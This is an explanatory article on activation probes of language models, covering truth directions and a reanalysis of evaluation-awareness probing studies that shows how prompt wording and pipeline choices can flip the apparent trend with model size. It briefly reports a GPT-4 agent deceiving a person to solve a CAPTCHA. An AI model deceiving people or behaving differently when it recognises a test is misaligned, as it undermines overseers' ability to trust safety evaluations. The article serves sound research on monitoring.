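# How the choice of prompts changes what is read from a language model's activations

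## What is read from a model's activations, and where do the inputs enter?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. Researchers search activations for signs that the model treats a statement as true, is deceiving a user, or has recognised that it is being tested, because activations might show what the output conceals. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to have poor eyesight. The agent had written in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, but such notes will not always exist.

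The technique is already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the detectors that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Such detectors need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

A model produces activations only when it processes a text, so anyone who reads them must first choose which texts to give it.

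### From text to activations

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector at each token rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Here, an activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one token.

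*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 32 layers. At each layer, the residual stream holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million numbers, and a researcher has to decide which to look at.

Inside each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that attention draws only on the current token and the ones before it. The activation at the last word of a sentence therefore depends on everything that came earlier, including any instructions, so the same statement can have different activations after different prompts.

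Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special. If the whole space were rotated and the model's matrices adjusted to match, the model's behaviour would stay the same. This is one reason researchers usually look for a concept along a direction in the space rather than in a single coordinate.

### Building a readout

A readout is any procedure that turns activations into a score or statement about what the model represents. To read out truth, for example, a researcher starts by writing texts that differ in truth and, ideally, in nothing else. Marks and Tegmark use fixed sentence patterns such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", completed correctly or incorrectly. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) instead wrap each text in a request to consider how much of the concept it contains. They report that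 5 to 128 texts are typically enough.

Next the researcher runs the model on these texts and chooses which layer and token to read activations from. Marks and Tegmark chose by experiment. They took the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and swapped in activations from the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, one position and layer at a time, recording which swaps pushed the model towards answering "true". Swaps at the end of the statement were among those that did, so they read the activations at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, their plots sometimes grouped statements by that word, with all those ending in "China" together whether true or false.

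That leaves two piles of vectors, one for each class. The simplest way to get a direction from them is the difference of means:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over the positive texts (the true ones) and μ⁻ the average over the negative ones. To score a new activation x, the researcher multiplies it with θ coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products:

s(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

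The common alternative is a logistic probe, a small classifier that outputs a probability. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, it has the form

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where h is the activation, y its label and μ the average of all activations used for fitting. An optimiser searches for the w that brings these probabilities closest to the labels, and w then serves as the direction. (Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, find directions without any labels.)

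Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions on the same data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a logistic probe uses every data point, not just the two averages, so it can separate the classes better when the line between the averages is not the best direction for separating them. Marks and Tegmark describe a drawback. Suppose truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another, not quite at right angles to it. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel the interference, so the result no longer points along truth. The difference of means avoids this tilt, but only if the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. If the feature is more common among the true ones, θ will partly point along that feature as well.

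Difference-of-means directions also seem to be more stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) built directions from separate halves of its English, Hausa and Yoruba data and checked how well they agreed. Difference-of-means directions agreed more closely than those from logistic probes in all 23 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two halves of the same collection share its quirks.

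### Judging a readout

Researchers usually test a finished readout on labelled inputs that were not used to build it, and report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to diagnostic testing in medicine, explains this area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1, and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and a value near 0 means the readout ranks almost every pair backwards.

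AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new setting raised every score by 10, the AUROC would stay the same, but any fixed alarm threshold would become useless.

To compare two directions with each other, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built many directions for a model's awareness of being evaluated, each from a different wording, and found an average cosine of 0.37 between them, an angle of about 68 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so directions with a cosine of 0.37 clearly have something in common, though they are far from identical.

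### Three places where inputs enter

The fitting set consists of the inputs from which the researcher builds the direction. Change it, and the direction itself changes.

The scoring set is the labelled inputs on which the researcher tests the finished readout. Changing it may raise or lower the direction's AUROC but does not change the direction itself. The scoring inputs can look different from the fitting prompts. In Noël's study, the fitting prompts present identical tasks in wording that suggests either a test or ordinary use. The scoring set has 400 items, with synthetic multiple-choice questions in one class and real user requests in the other.

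The context of use is the setting in which someone relies on the readout, usually without labels to check it against. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short inputs did badly on long ones. Fitting on long inputs would have raised training costs more than tenfold, so they mostly changed how the probe combines its scores across tokens. Averaging the scores over a long document dilutes the effect of one harmful passage, while taking the highest score does not. These changes dealt with length, but the probes still needed varied training data to handle other shifts in the inputs.

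Context can also come from earlier in the same conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction for factuality on yes/no questions in an otherwise empty prompt, then applied the same direction to questions of the same form at the end of a dialogue. The preceding text was different, and attention carries information from that text forward to the activations at the question.

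One change of wording can enter at more than one of these places. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that follow the question "Is the following correct?". They fitted separate probes under each template and measured the cosine between them, which tests the effect of changing the fitting set. They also applied the probes fitted on bare statements to activations from the question template, which keeps the direction fixed and changes only the activations being scored.

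At each of these places someone has to settle the collection conditions, meaning everything about the inputs and their processing that is fixed when the activations are gathered:

- the wording of the prompts, and how many there are
- the template around them: bare text, a question, or a chat format that marks the turns of user and assistant
- the system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's first message
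- the source of the responses: the model under study (on-policy) or some other writer (off-policy)
- the tokens: the last one, the one that names the concept, or an average over all of them
- the layers, and the rule for choosing among them
- details of processing, such as whether to drop blank tokens, whether to shorten long prompts, and how the prompt file encodes line breaks

The later items can determine whether a study gets a result at all, even though they look like technicalities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probes from 16 pairs of prompts and uses the last token by default. In Nemotron3-49B, one of its six models, that probe is near chance in all but the first few layers, so the study adds an average over all tokens for that model. In *Concept Direction Reliability*, changing a threshold in the layer-selection rule changed which layer was chosen, or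 whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 cases. Noël tried to reconstruct a published pipeline and found that its description left out the choice of layers, the token filter, the truncation and the line breaks.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The second is 1 when the prompt's format is multiple choice and 0 when it is free text.

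One researcher collects fitting set A, in which every positive example happens to be a multiple-choice question and every negative example is free text. The positives lie at (1, 1) and the negatives at (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 1). Another researcher collects fitting set B, entirely in free text. Its positives lie at (1, 0) and its negatives at (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

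| Input | Position | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, concept absent | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Free text, concept present | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple choice, concept absent | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple choice, concept present | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The researchers disagree about a multiple-choice question that doesn't contain the concept. It scores 1 under A and 0 under B. A logistic probe would not have helped, because the points in each fitting set lie on a single line, so the probe would find the same direction.

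The usual test would not have revealed the flaw in A either, because each direction reaches an AUROC of 1 on both its own fitting set and the other researcher's. The flaw appears only when the scoring set separates concept from format. With positives at (1, 0) and negatives at (0, 1), direction B still reaches 1, but A gives every input the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a version of the problem that even that scoring set fails to expose. Let T be the concept and N the nuisance, here the format, each either 0 or 1. Compare the scores T and T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. Under the second score, every positive input gets at least 1 and every negative input at most α, so both scores have an AUROC of 1 on any mixture of inputs. But the second score also changes with the format. To detect this, a researcher has to change the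 format while holding the concept fixed and check whether the score changes.

### Why a reading can change

When new prompts produce a new reading, the measurement may be noisy or arbitrary. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces noise but not arbitrariness. Noël observes that many prompts fit the description "a prompt that announces an evaluation", and that the method has no rule for choosing among them. If equally sensible wordings give different numbers, part of any one number comes from the researcher's phrasing. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement with many wordings.

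Alternatively, the instrument may track something other than the concept, as direction A partly tracks format. Its readings may then be perfectly repeatable but still wrong about the concept. Klein tests for this with edits meant to change only the nuisance property. For a probe that distinguishes surgeons from nurses, for example, the edits swap the gender of the person in a biography but keep the occupation the same.

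A reading can also change because the model's internal state changed. A model that has taken on a role may well represent some claims differently. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to a model and found that its factuality scores flipped for questions on that topic, while scores for general questions stayed roughly the same. If the direction used to compute the scores had stopped working altogether, it should have failed on both kinds of question. The result does not rule out that the direction partly tracks which answer suits the conversation.

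We cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened. If a change of context moves an activation from x to x′, the score changes by θ · (x′ − x), which reduces a shift in thousands of dimensions to a single number. The score can also stay the same when the activation changes. In the two-dimensional example, an activation that moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) loses the concept entirely, but its score under A is 1 before and after.

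## Does a score describe the model or the prompt used to obtain it?

Researchers often read a concept from several models' activations, give each model one score and compare the scores. They have done this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If larger models are better at this, safety tests will become less reliable as models grow. Two groups used almost the same method to measure how evaluation awareness changes with model size, but disagreed about the direction of the change. A third study then found that rewording the prompts can produce either result.

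### Two studies of one trend

The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and ran each one twice, once with each answer appended. They took the difference between the average activations at the two answers as a direction. They tested it on prompts labelled as testing or deployment from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the direction reached an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer.

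Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They found that scores rose with size, described the rise as a power law (the score grows as a fixed power of the parameter count), and proposed using it to forecast the awareness of larger models. They left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training.

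*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Among the Qwen models, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. The paper also reported that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness moves from late in small models to early in large ones.

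*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, from August 2026, still cites the first result as a reason to think that evaluation awareness is unlikely to decline.

### Changing only the framing

Noël tested how changing only the wording affects such scores. Six framings describe the task as an evaluation, such as a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a certification. Six others suggest ordinary use, such as customer support or an application that calls the model automatically. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gives 36 pairs. Both framings in a pair surround the same task text, and each pair gives one difference-of-means direction per model and layer.

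Noël then scores each direction on the same 400 labelled items that Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek used. The score for a model is

S = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

Because of the absolute value, a direction that ranks the items backwards counts as much as one that ranks them correctly. A score of 0.19 therefore means the best layer had an AUROC of either 0.69 or 0.31.

The main comparison covers four Qwen2.5 models. The three pairs below use the same evaluation framing, a statement that an oversight team is watching the session live, and differ only in the deployment framing.

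| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job for a user | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models look more aware of being tested with the first deployment framing, but the smallest model looks the most aware with the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count ranges from −0.988 to +0.939. It is positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

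All three deployment framings state that nobody is grading the model, and a researcher could plausibly have written any of them. But one describes a multi-step job and another a conversation with an ordinary person, and a difference of means also reflects such contrasts.

With only four models, the signs of the trends could be noise. Noël calculates that if every trend were random noise around zero, all six evaluation framings would still show both signs with a probability of 0.83, so the sign changes alone can't rule this out. Noël therefore split the scoring items into random halves 20 times and computed the 36 trends separately on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller number of items. A given pair of framings therefore produces much the same trend on new items, at least for these four models.

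The directions show the same pattern. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. Different pairs gave the average of 0.37 mentioned earlier. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. (A low cosine does not by itself mean that two directions will classify inputs differently, which is why the scores matter more here.)

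The direction computed from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the pair's full direction. This agreement probably reflects the design more than the concept. The task text is the same on both sides of the pair, so most of its contribution cancels in the subtraction, leaving the framing. In the contrastive set that Manek released, where the questions vary, the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction.

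### Prompts as a sample

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark raised this problem in psychology, criticising experiments that drew conclusions about language in general from a handful of words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging. Suppose a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Most researchers would want to report that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The usual analysis allows for differences between participants but treats the six words as if no others existed, so strictly it supports a conclusion about those six words only.

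Adding participants makes the error worse, because it makes the result look more certain without providing any information about other stimuli. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate differences between stimuli and compared the usual analysis with one that treats the stimuli as a sample. The second analysis gave effects that were 17% smaller on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and 67% smaller with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

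Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the fallacy can raise the false positive rate to at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, developed a general remedy using a statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples from larger populations.

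The framings in a probe study correspond to the words. A researcher who uses one pair of framings has a sample of one pair, however many items the scoring set contains.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, can be used to calculate how much the choice of prompt matters. It starts with the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. A facet is any choice in the measurement that could reasonably have been different.

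*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), an introduction to the theory, uses a writing test as an example. The students are the object of measurement, and the essay prompts and raters are facets. Some essay prompts are harder for everyone, which lowers all the marks but does not change the ranking of students. Other prompts suit some students better than others, which does change the ranking.

For probes, the models take the place of the students, and the facets are prompts and items. Each score breaks down into a sum:

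score = overall mean + model + prompt + items + (model × prompt) + (model × items) + (prompt × items) + residual

The "model" term measures how far a model scores above or below the others on average, across all the prompts and items the researcher would accept. The "prompt" term measures how much a prompt raises or lowers the scores of all models together. The "model × prompt" interaction measures how much a prompt moves one model's score beyond what the other terms predict. The residual is everything else.

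The variance of each term is called its variance component. To estimate the components, a researcher scores every model with every prompt on several separate blocks of items. Part of the variation among the models' averages comes from interactions and noise. The researcher estimates this part from the other averages and subtracts it, which leaves the model's own component.

The components then give the generalizability coefficient for a study that averages over k prompts and n blocks of items:

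Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the component for the model, σ²ₘₚ for model × prompt, σ²ₘᵢ for model × items, and σ²ᵣ for the residual. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variance in observed differences between models that comes from the models themselves. Researchers often aim for at least 0.80. The prompt's own term does not appear, because it moves all models equally and cannot change their order. (A second coefficient, Φ, includes it and suits cases where the level of a score matters as well as the ranking.)

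Take invented components of 1 for the model, 12 for model × prompt, 1 for model × items and 4 for the residual.

| Prompts | Item blocks | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 12 + 1 + 4) | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 / (1 + 12 + 0.1 + 0.4) | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1.2 + 1 + 0.4) | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 / (1 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.04) | 0.43 |

Using ten times as many items barely raises the coefficient. With one prompt, even an infinite number of items would only bring it to 1/13, or about 0.08, because the 12 stays in the denominator. With ten item blocks, reaching 0.80 would take 83 prompts.

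Scoring more items reduces noise because the errors on individual items tend to cancel. It doesn't remove an interaction between prompt and model, because a given prompt shifts a given model in the same way on every item. In Noël's data, the 0.5B model scores 0.054 above the 7B model under the private-chat framing and 0.047 below it under the agent framing. A larger scoring set would measure both gaps more precisely, but they would still have opposite signs. Finding out what the models do on average requires testing more prompts.

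### How many prompts a comparison needs

The invented components are in roughly the same proportion as those Noël found for the four Qwen2.5 models, where the model × prompt component was 13.4 times the model × items component. The model itself accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The coefficient was 0.018 for a study with one pair of framings and one block of items. It would rise to 0.021 with unlimited items and to 0.541 with unlimited prompts.

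A simpler check that doesn't use variance components leads to the same conclusion. Each of the 36 pairs gives a ranking of the four models, and Kendall's W measures how well these rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.066, compared with a median of 0.740 in simulated designs of the same shape with real differences between the models. Averaging over all the pairs also shrank the differences between the four models, from a span of 0.102 in Manek's published scores to 0.023 in Noël's averages.

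Noël gives several estimates of how many prompts are enough, depending on the assumptions. With the between-model variance measured in Qwen2.5, no number of prompts reaches 0.80 unless the researcher also adds items. If the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine pairs would be enough. That estimate is optimistic because the published scores come from a single set of prompts, so their spread includes some of the interaction that the calculation is supposed to remove. In another family, OLMo-2, the measured variance components imply that ten pairs are needed.

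Nine or ten may still be too few, because the 36 pairs are made from only six framings of each kind and so are not independent. If one evaluation framing happens to favour a certain model, it does so in all six of its pairs. Noël's full design has a coefficient of 0.629 when the analysis ignores this overlap and 0.257 when it accounts for it. On the second analysis, reaching 0.80 would take 56 evaluation framings.

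A researcher could also avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. In Brennan's example, a test with three essay prompts and two raters has a coefficient of 0.74 if the results are meant to apply to other essay prompts, and 0.88 if they are meant to apply only to those three. A probe study could likewise use one standard set of framings and report scores for that set alone. The scores would be useful for tracking one model through training, for example, but they would not support a claim that larger models are more aware of being tested.

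Researchers also have to decide which prompts count as interchangeable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) argues that, for language models that grade essays and similar work, this is a decision about the concept being measured. A rewording that adds a grading criterion creates a different instrument. By the same reasoning, someone might object that awareness of a leaderboard and awareness of a live safety review are different concepts, and that Noël has averaged over them.

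Kishore also shows that a high coefficient doesn't guarantee that the scores measure only what was intended. In a simulated example, Kishore deliberately made the scores reward longer answers. Four prompts and three models together still reached a coefficient of 0.93, but part of what the analysis counted as signal was length. If every framing yields a direction that partly tracks some surface feature of the scoring items, averaging over more framings will measure that feature more reliably.

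### What a meaningless direction scores

Wording alone distinguishes the two classes of scoring items. Noël trained a classifier only on counts of 725 words, and it separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted the testing class, and "write" and "message" predicted the deployment class. This is unsurprising, because the testing items are multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real requests.

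Nguyen and colleagues had looked for shortcuts of this kind, but their baselines covered only prompt length and special characters, and the shortcut was in the vocabulary. The classifier based on length reached 0.584, close to Noël's figure of 0.595, and the one based on special characters reached 0.598. Both were far below the probe's 0.816, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features.

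The 0.993 does not mean that the probes read vocabulary. The classifier learned from the labels of the scoring set and the probes did not, so the two figures are not comparable. It does mean that a direction can score well by responding to the format of a question. (Tests that separate a concept from such companions come later.)

To find out how well a direction with no information about testing would do, Noël reused the contrastive set that Manek released. The normal direction is the average difference between the two members of each pair. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

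d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i. Everything else, including the choice of the best layer, stays the same. Noël repeated this 200 times and averaged the scores of the resulting directions. A real direction should score above this average.

Noël compared the floor with Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models, using two prompt layouts from Manek's notebook. The floor was high, at 70% to 116% of the published score across the eight comparisons.

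This is partly because the score takes the best result from 24 to 36 layers and counts backwards rankings as successes, so even a useless direction has many chances to score well. The classes also differ along many directions. If they differed along only one, a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would almost always miss it. Noël found that random directions separate the classes with an AUROC of about 0.6 at a single layer when backwards rankings count as successes.

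Which models scored two standard deviations above their floor depended on the layout. One model did so under the first layout, and two others did so under the second. The 0.5B model's published score was 0.211, and its floor was 0.148 under one layout and 0.206 under the other. The 7B model's score of 0.190 was below both of its floors.

These results do not show that the models lack a representation of being tested. A good direction could also score near the floor if almost any direction scores high on the scoring set.

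### Choices that the papers leave out

The two layouts add to the processing choices that the published description leaves open. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with that description, and treated the version as another facet. The version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. The coefficient was 0.526 with the version held fixed, but fell to 0.041 when the result also had to hold for other versions.

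Some of these choices are very small. A spreadsheet file once changed the line-break characters, which changed how the model split the text into tokens. This alone reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates and got substantially higher scores with the default than with the other two. They attribute this to the developers having optimised the default template, and used that template. Using the default is a sensible convention, but each model family's score then depends on a template that differs between developers.

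Noël produced all 12 versions alone, from one description. Other research groups might agree more closely because they copy each other's code, or less closely because they make choices Noël did not think of.

### What happens to the published claims

One of the disputed claims, that scores tend to rise with model size, still holds in Noël's reanalysis. Chaudhary and colleagues' scores correlate with model size at +0.600. Some of this correlation could come from using each model's best-scoring layer, since larger models tend to have more layers and the best of many layers will score higher by chance. After Noël subtracted an estimate of this effect, the correlation was still +0.561.

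The claim has passed only this one test. Noël did not run the sign-flipping control on these models, which would have required processing the prompts again with 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody has varied the framings across the models either. A correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two thirds of the variance in the scores unexplained, which is a lot for a law meant to make predictions about larger models.

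Manek's finding about depth held up less well. AUROC changes little across the layers near its peak, so small changes in the items can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the most extreme one. This method therefore cannot show whether the best layer shifts with model size, though it may well do so.

Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two studies to their prompts, but the wording of the fitting prompts can hardly explain it. Both studies report taking these prompts from Nguyen and colleagues, as a set of 203 entries that they left unmodified.

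The studies tested different models, with only the Gemma and Llama families in common, and in different generations. Chaudhary and colleagues report in an appendix that the Qwen models they excluded did not become more aware with size, which agrees with Manek. Noël's experiment shows that wording could produce such a disagreement, but it probably did not do so here. The choice of model families, perhaps together with differences in processing, looks like a better explanation.

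Two of the released score files have their layers and items swapped relative to the others, which may be another, more mundane cause. The sign of one published trend depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël has asked both groups about it.

The case for excluding Qwen is also weaker than it looked. If small Qwen models score unusually high because they saw the benchmark in training, they should score high under any framing. In Noël's data, the small models outscored the large ones under only 18 of the 36 pairs. Manek tested for memorisation directly by giving each model the first 60% of a benchmark question and comparing its continuation with the real one. The overlap was low for every model and no higher for Qwen than for the others. Neither result rules out that the models had read about AI evaluations more generally.

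### Were the framings too diverse?

One objection to Noël's experiment is that anyone can make a measurement look unstable by choosing odd enough prompts. Noël replies that the correlations from both published studies fall inside the range that the 36 pairs produce, so the framings do not go beyond current practice. This reply is weak because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94, and almost any correlation would fall inside it. The published studies also built their directions from answers to yes/no questions rather than from framings around a task.

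The framing texts are ordinary paragraphs that fit the published description of the method, and the score's sign reverses even when the evaluation framing stays the same. The method gives no reason to exclude any of these texts, for example by preferring a private chat to an agent's job as the standard example of deployment. Noël acknowledges that the framings were designed rather than sampled from what researchers actually write, so the prompt effect could be smaller in practice.

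The small number of models is a more serious limit. The main figures come from four models in one family, so Noël repeated the experiment on two others. The coefficients below are for one pair of framings and one block of items. Noël recalculated the Qwen2.5 figure on the same basis as the other two, so it is 0.012 here rather than 0.018.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Share of pairs with a positive correlation | Variance due to the model | Coefficient |
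|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In every family, some correlations are positive and others negative, the interaction between model and prompt is larger than the model's own component, and the coefficient is far below 0.80. But the coefficients differ by a factor of more than 20, so the 0.8% does not hold across families. Most correlations in every family are positive. In OLMo-2, a pair picked at random would show a rising trend five times out of six, which fits the claim of Chaudhary and colleagues better than the Qwen2.5 results do.

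A coefficient also depends on which models are compared. Noël first calculated a between-family coefficient from seven models in three families, using a single pair of framings, and it was almost zero. Adding SmolLM2, a family of three very small models, raised it to 0.640. Noël does not count this as an improvement because the new family also differs from the others in size, and the analysis cannot separate the effect of family from that of size.

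Studies of what models say, rather than their activations, give mixed evidence on how common such large prompt effects are. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five prompt formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format, and Hung estimates that a reliable profile of a model's preferences would take about 38 formats. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), by contrast, compared three prompting strategies and found little variance due to the prompt, even after counting its interaction with the model.

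## Does a probe fitted on one set of prompts work on another?

Noël varied the fitting prompts but scored every direction on the same 400 items. In practice, the scoring inputs usually change too. For example, a researcher might fit a lie detector on short factual statements, and a company might run it on long conversations. Studies of such transfer have reported AUROCs close to 1, close to 0.5 and sometimes close to 0.

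### The search for a general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark provided some of the best early evidence that truth probes transfer. They fitted probes on comparisons between numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") and tested them on translations of Spanish words. The probes were 97% accurate in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with those of a classifier given only the wording of the statements. That classifier scored 0.49 on the translations, so shared vocabulary can't explain the transfer. The published transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements looks much weaker. A wording classifier fitted on the "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because any pair of numbers that makes "larger than" true makes "smaller than" false. The probe for the 13B model scored only 0.07, and the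 probe for the 70B model scored 0.55.

Earlier truth classifiers also failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions in the model's activations. As Poulis and colleagues describe them, a general direction t_G separates true from false statements in any form, while a polarity direction t_P separates them in affirmative statements and, with the opposite sign, in negated ones.

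A simplified version shows how the failure comes about. Write an activation as

x = τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If the fitting set has only affirmative statements, the difference of means points along t_G + t_P. A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P, so its score is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

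A false negated statement gets the same number with the opposite sign. The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and ranks false ones above true ones if t_P is longer. If the fitting set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels out of the means and the probe finds t_G. This direction works on both kinds of statement, but it cannot be found from affirmative statements alone.

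The balance between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction about 10%. Probes fitted on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33%. In the middle layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, and probes fitted on affirmative statements transferred well to negated ones. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore conclude either that probes transfer or that they don't, depending on the layer. Testing on held-out affirmative statements would not reveal the failure, since the probes classified these almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards.

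### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most of this work used bare statements as prompts. Poulis and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for a judgement. They used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and nine tasks. Three tasks require recalling facts about cities (a plain statement, a negated one, or two joined by "and"), three require counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, and three are arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

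On the recall tasks, the direction from bare statements was almost at right angles to the direction from statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". On the counting and arithmetic tasks, the two directions were closer, but only in the last layers. The exact wording of the question mattered far less. Asking for "TRUE or FALSE" and asking whether the model can evaluate the statement gave closely aligned directions.

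Probes fitted on bare statements also did worse on activations from the question prompts. The drop was moderate for arithmetic and consistently large for counting. For plain and negated statements, AUROC fell sharply at some layers but not at others.

The two templates end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, and the probes read the last token. Poulis and colleagues therefore replaced the colon with a full stop, which hardly changed the directions. Removing the word "Answer" from the end while keeping the question changed them much more, bringing them close to the directions from bare statements.

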